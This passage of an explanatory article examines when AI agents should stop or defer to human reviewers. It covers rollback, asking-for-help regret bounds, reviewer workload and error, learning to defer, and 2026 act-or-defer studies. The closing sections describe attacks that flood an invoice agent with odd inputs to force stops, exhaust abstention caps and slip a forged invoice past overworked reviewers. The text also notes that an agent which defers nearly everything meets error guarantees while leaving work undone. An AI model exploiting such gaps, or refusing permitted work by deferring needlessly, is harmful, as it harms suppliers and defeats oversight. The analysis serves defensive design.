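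Agents often have no way to revert their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Restoring the agent's own memory is easier, but it would have sufficed in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In 56 of the 95, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. They also cite a benchmark in which agents that retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated the external action in 53% of trials. For the invoice agent, that could mean paying a supplier twice.

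Developers can remove some unsafe stopping points in advance. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a group of steps as a unit that takes effect only if all its conditions hold, like a database transaction. The two ledger entries would then appear together or not at all. For actions that can't be undone, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval beforehand, however confident the agent is.

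### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask a question and then continue avoids many of these problems. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often such an agent has to ask. In each of $T$ rounds it sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the right action for that input according to the mentor's own policy. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm) in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus its own:

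$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{mentor})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{agent}).$$

The agent never observes $\mu_t$. It relies on local generalisation, the assumption that copying the mentor's action from another input raises the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

With this assumption alone, the worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. For example, suppose $L=1$ and the inputs fall into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own right action. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it is wrong in about 450,000 of a million rounds. Each mistake carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

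The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The inputs must also be spread out enough that no small region suddenly receives most of them, unless the class satisfies a stricter condition. The agent follows a policy chosen by how well each candidate has matched the mentor's past answers, but asks if no nearby past answer supports the proposed action. Learning from the answers limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. With $n$ input features and a largest distance $D$ between inputs, the bounds are, up to constants and logarithms,

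$$\text{regret}\lesssim T^{-1/(2n+1)},\qquad \text{questions}\lesssim T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\,(1+D^n).$$

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents whose actions affect later states, with no resets. Regret here is how much less total reward the agent earns than the mentor would have earned from the same start, so it keeps growing if the agent gets permanently stuck. Under similar assumptions, including that similar states lead to similar consequences when the agent copies the mentor's action, regret and the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

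The table shows the size of these terms for a million steps, ignoring constants, logarithms and the spread of the inputs.

| Input features | Catastrophe regret (2024) | Steps with a question (2024) | Steps with a question (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% | 93% |

For the 2025 result, the last column also gives the average reward lost per step, as a share of the maximum. With 100 features the agent would ask almost constantly, and a language model's representation of an invoice has far more than 100. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs exact distances between states, a requirement they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Starting from existing data, such as Company A's records, could considerably reduce the number of questions.

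The method in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) needs no distances and makes almost no assumptions about the environment. The mentor may act partly at random and use the whole history, but the mentor's policy must be on a countable list of candidates, each with a prior weight. The agent keeps a set of the most plausible candidates and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the mentor with the remaining probability. For example, if one candidate posts an entry with probability 90% and refers it with probability 10%, while another posts it with probability 60% and refers it with probability 40%, the agent posts with probability 60%, refers with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%.

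If $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $w$ is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy, and $\alpha$ controls how many candidates the agent takes seriously. It follows that the number of questions grows at most as $T^{2/3}$. The true policy stays in the plausible set throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. While it does, events that are very unlikely under the mentor remain unlikely under the agent, although the limit on their probability shrinks only with a power of the logarithm.

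The constants in the bound on questions are so large that, with two actions, $w=1/1{,}000$ and $\alpha=1/100{,}000$, the bound is uninformative until about $5\times10^{19}$ steps. Results can be much better in practice. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million candidate policies, the agent asked roughly 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

### The review load

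These theorems assume that the mentor answers at once, however many questions arrive. Suppose Company B has 1,000 runs a day, the agent stops in 20% of them, and each review takes 12 minutes. The daily load is

$$1{,}000\times0.20\times12\text{ minutes}=40\text{ hours},$$

or full-time work for five accountants. Four accountants would finish 160 of the 200 reviews, leaving 800 cases waiting after 20 working days.

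Processing 1,000 invoices from scratch at 15 minutes each would take an accountant 250 hours, so the agent still saves a lot of work. But the accountant might need 25 minutes to sort out a half-finished run. If the agent also stopped in 64% of runs, as in the earlier example of unfamiliar states, reviews would take 267 hours, more than doing all the work by hand.

A low stop rate per call can also mean many interruptions. If an agent does 1,000 runs a day of 50 calls each, asks about 1% of its calls, and continues after each answer, it asks 500 questions a day.

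### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers also make errors, which a bound on selective risk leaves out. If the agent accepts a share $\phi$ of runs with selective risk $R$, and reviewers are wrong on a share $E$ of the rest, the error rate of the whole system is

$$\phi R+(1-\phi)E.$$

Suppose the agent accepts 800 of 1,000 runs and gets 1% of those wrong, and that it would get 10% of the other 200 wrong if it had to finish them.

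| Who finishes the 200 stopped runs | Errors in those runs | Error rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 0 | 0.8% |
| A reviewer who errs 5% of the time | 10 | 1.8% |
| The agent | 20 | 2.8% |
| An overworked reviewer who errs 15% of the time | 30 | 3.8% |

The agent's selective risk is 1% in all three rows with a reviewer, but the system does worse with an overworked reviewer than with no review.

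Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues studied in 2018, includes the reviewer in the objective. With $M$ for the reviewer's answer and $c$ for the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error, the system minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[g(X)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\ne Y\}+(1-g(X))\big(\mathbf 1\{M\ne Y\}+c\big)\Big].$$

The best rule defers an input only when the agent's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than $c$. An input that is hard for both should stay with the agent or go to someone better qualified. Learning this rule requires cases that have both the reviewer's answer and a correct answer established independently. The standard objective also holds the reviewer's error rate fixed, although that rate may rise as the agent defers more.

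### Act-or-defer results from 2026

Language models differ greatly in how readily they defer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and told them how accurate a simple predictor was on similar cases. The accuracy at which a model deferred half the time was an estimated 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and model size did not predict it.

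Under Chow's rule, if an error is penalized four times as heavily as a referral, a model should defer when its accuracy is below 75%. Stating this penalty ratio and allowing more reasoning raised the share of correct decisions to act or defer from 62.0% to 78.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 64.7% to 87.1% for GPT-5-mini. Fine-tuning Qwen on worked penalty calculations raised its share to nearly 100%, but this fell to about 84% when it was not told its accuracy. The model had learned to apply the rule but still could not reliably estimate its own accuracy.

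Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, let three models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds the $k$ most similar debates in its labelled data and computes a lower limit on the chance that the current answer is right:

$$\text{share right among the }k\;-\;\text{allowance for dissimilarity}\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

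The 12 comes from multiplying four rounds by three choices of $k$. The system acts once this limit reaches $1-\alpha$ and otherwise defers to a person. The accepted-error rate is then at most the error budget, $\alpha+\delta+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ covers information lost in summarising the debate. The theorem assumes exchangeable questions and valid values for $\varepsilon$ and the dissimilarity allowance.

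On the datasets where it acted, the method automated up to 84% of questions, with up to 96% accuracy on those, and used 9% to 12% of its error budget. Usage was low partly because the experimenters chose budgets that kept it at or below 10% on part of the training data.

The budgets were also loose. With the paper's settings of $\delta=3\%$, $\varepsilon=2\%$ and $k$ of at most 512, the lower limit cannot exceed 92.4% even if all 512 similar debates were right, so the method needs a budget of at least 12.6% to act at all. On one of the paper's six benchmarks, only about 5% of final answers are wrong, so a 12.6% budget would require no deferral. Meeting a 1% budget with $\delta=\varepsilon=0.2\%$ would take about 121,000 similar debates, all of them right. An exact binomial bound would need about 1,450 if each had the same chance of being right.

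Agreement between models is a weaker reason to act. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues found 586 questions on which all the debating models ended with the same wrong answer. The conformal sets contained more than one answer in 81.9% of these cases, so those questions would go to a person. The other 106 or so were not flagged. Simple probability thresholds caught about as many of the 586 as the conformal sets did, but without the guarantee on set coverage.

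All of these tests used single decisions. Deferring a single decision leaves no half-finished work, so the results don't show the consequences of deferring in the middle of a run.

### Forcing the system to stop

Someone who wants to disrupt Company B could send it invoices with strange layouts, currencies and tax codes. A program might generate 200 of them in a few seconds. If the agent rightly stops on each, they add 40 hours of review a day, and genuine suppliers wait longer to be paid.

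A guarantee against errors doesn't ensure availability, which needs a lower limit on how many legitimate tasks the system finishes on time. An agent that never acts satisfies every upper limit on accepted errors. In the 2024 result of Plaut and colleagues, the limit on questions to the mentor contains the factor $D^n$, where $D$ is the spread of the inputs and $n$ is the number of features, but the limit on harm does not. With ten features, an attacker who doubles the spread can multiply this factor by about 1,000 without weakening the harm guarantee.

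Some of the learners discussed earlier limit how often they abstain on ordinary inputs when an adversary adds its own. This protects ordinary invoices from unnecessary rejection, but the agent still sends any it rejects to the same queue as the attacker's.

An attacker may also use the flood of stopped cases to hide fraud. If the extra work raises reviewers' error rate from 5% to 15%, a forged invoice among those cases is three times as likely to get through. An attacker who can choose when the agent stops could also try to stop it after it has made one of two linked entries but before it makes the other.

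### Whether to cap abstentions

A cap on abstentions would keep the workload predictable and stop developers from meeting an error target by deferring nearly everything. But if the agent must act once it reaches the cap, an attacker can use up the day's allowance with 200 strange invoices and then send the forged one. The error guarantee would no longer hold, because it depends on the agent being free to abstain. The impossibility result of Plaut and colleagues also applies to a fixed lifetime cap on questions, so no algorithm can make such a cap safe in general.

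The company can instead cap the number of reviews and leave the remaining cases untouched until someone has time. This preserves the error guarantee but delays payments. This is usually the better choice for invoices, since a late payment is easier to fix than one sent to a criminal. It would be a poor choice for a system that must respond within seconds, where doing nothing can cause harm.

A separate review limit for each supplier would reduce the damage from a flood of review requests, provided attackers can't easily register under many supplier names. Reviewers should handle runs that stopped partway before those that never started, because other people may already be relying on the incomplete records.
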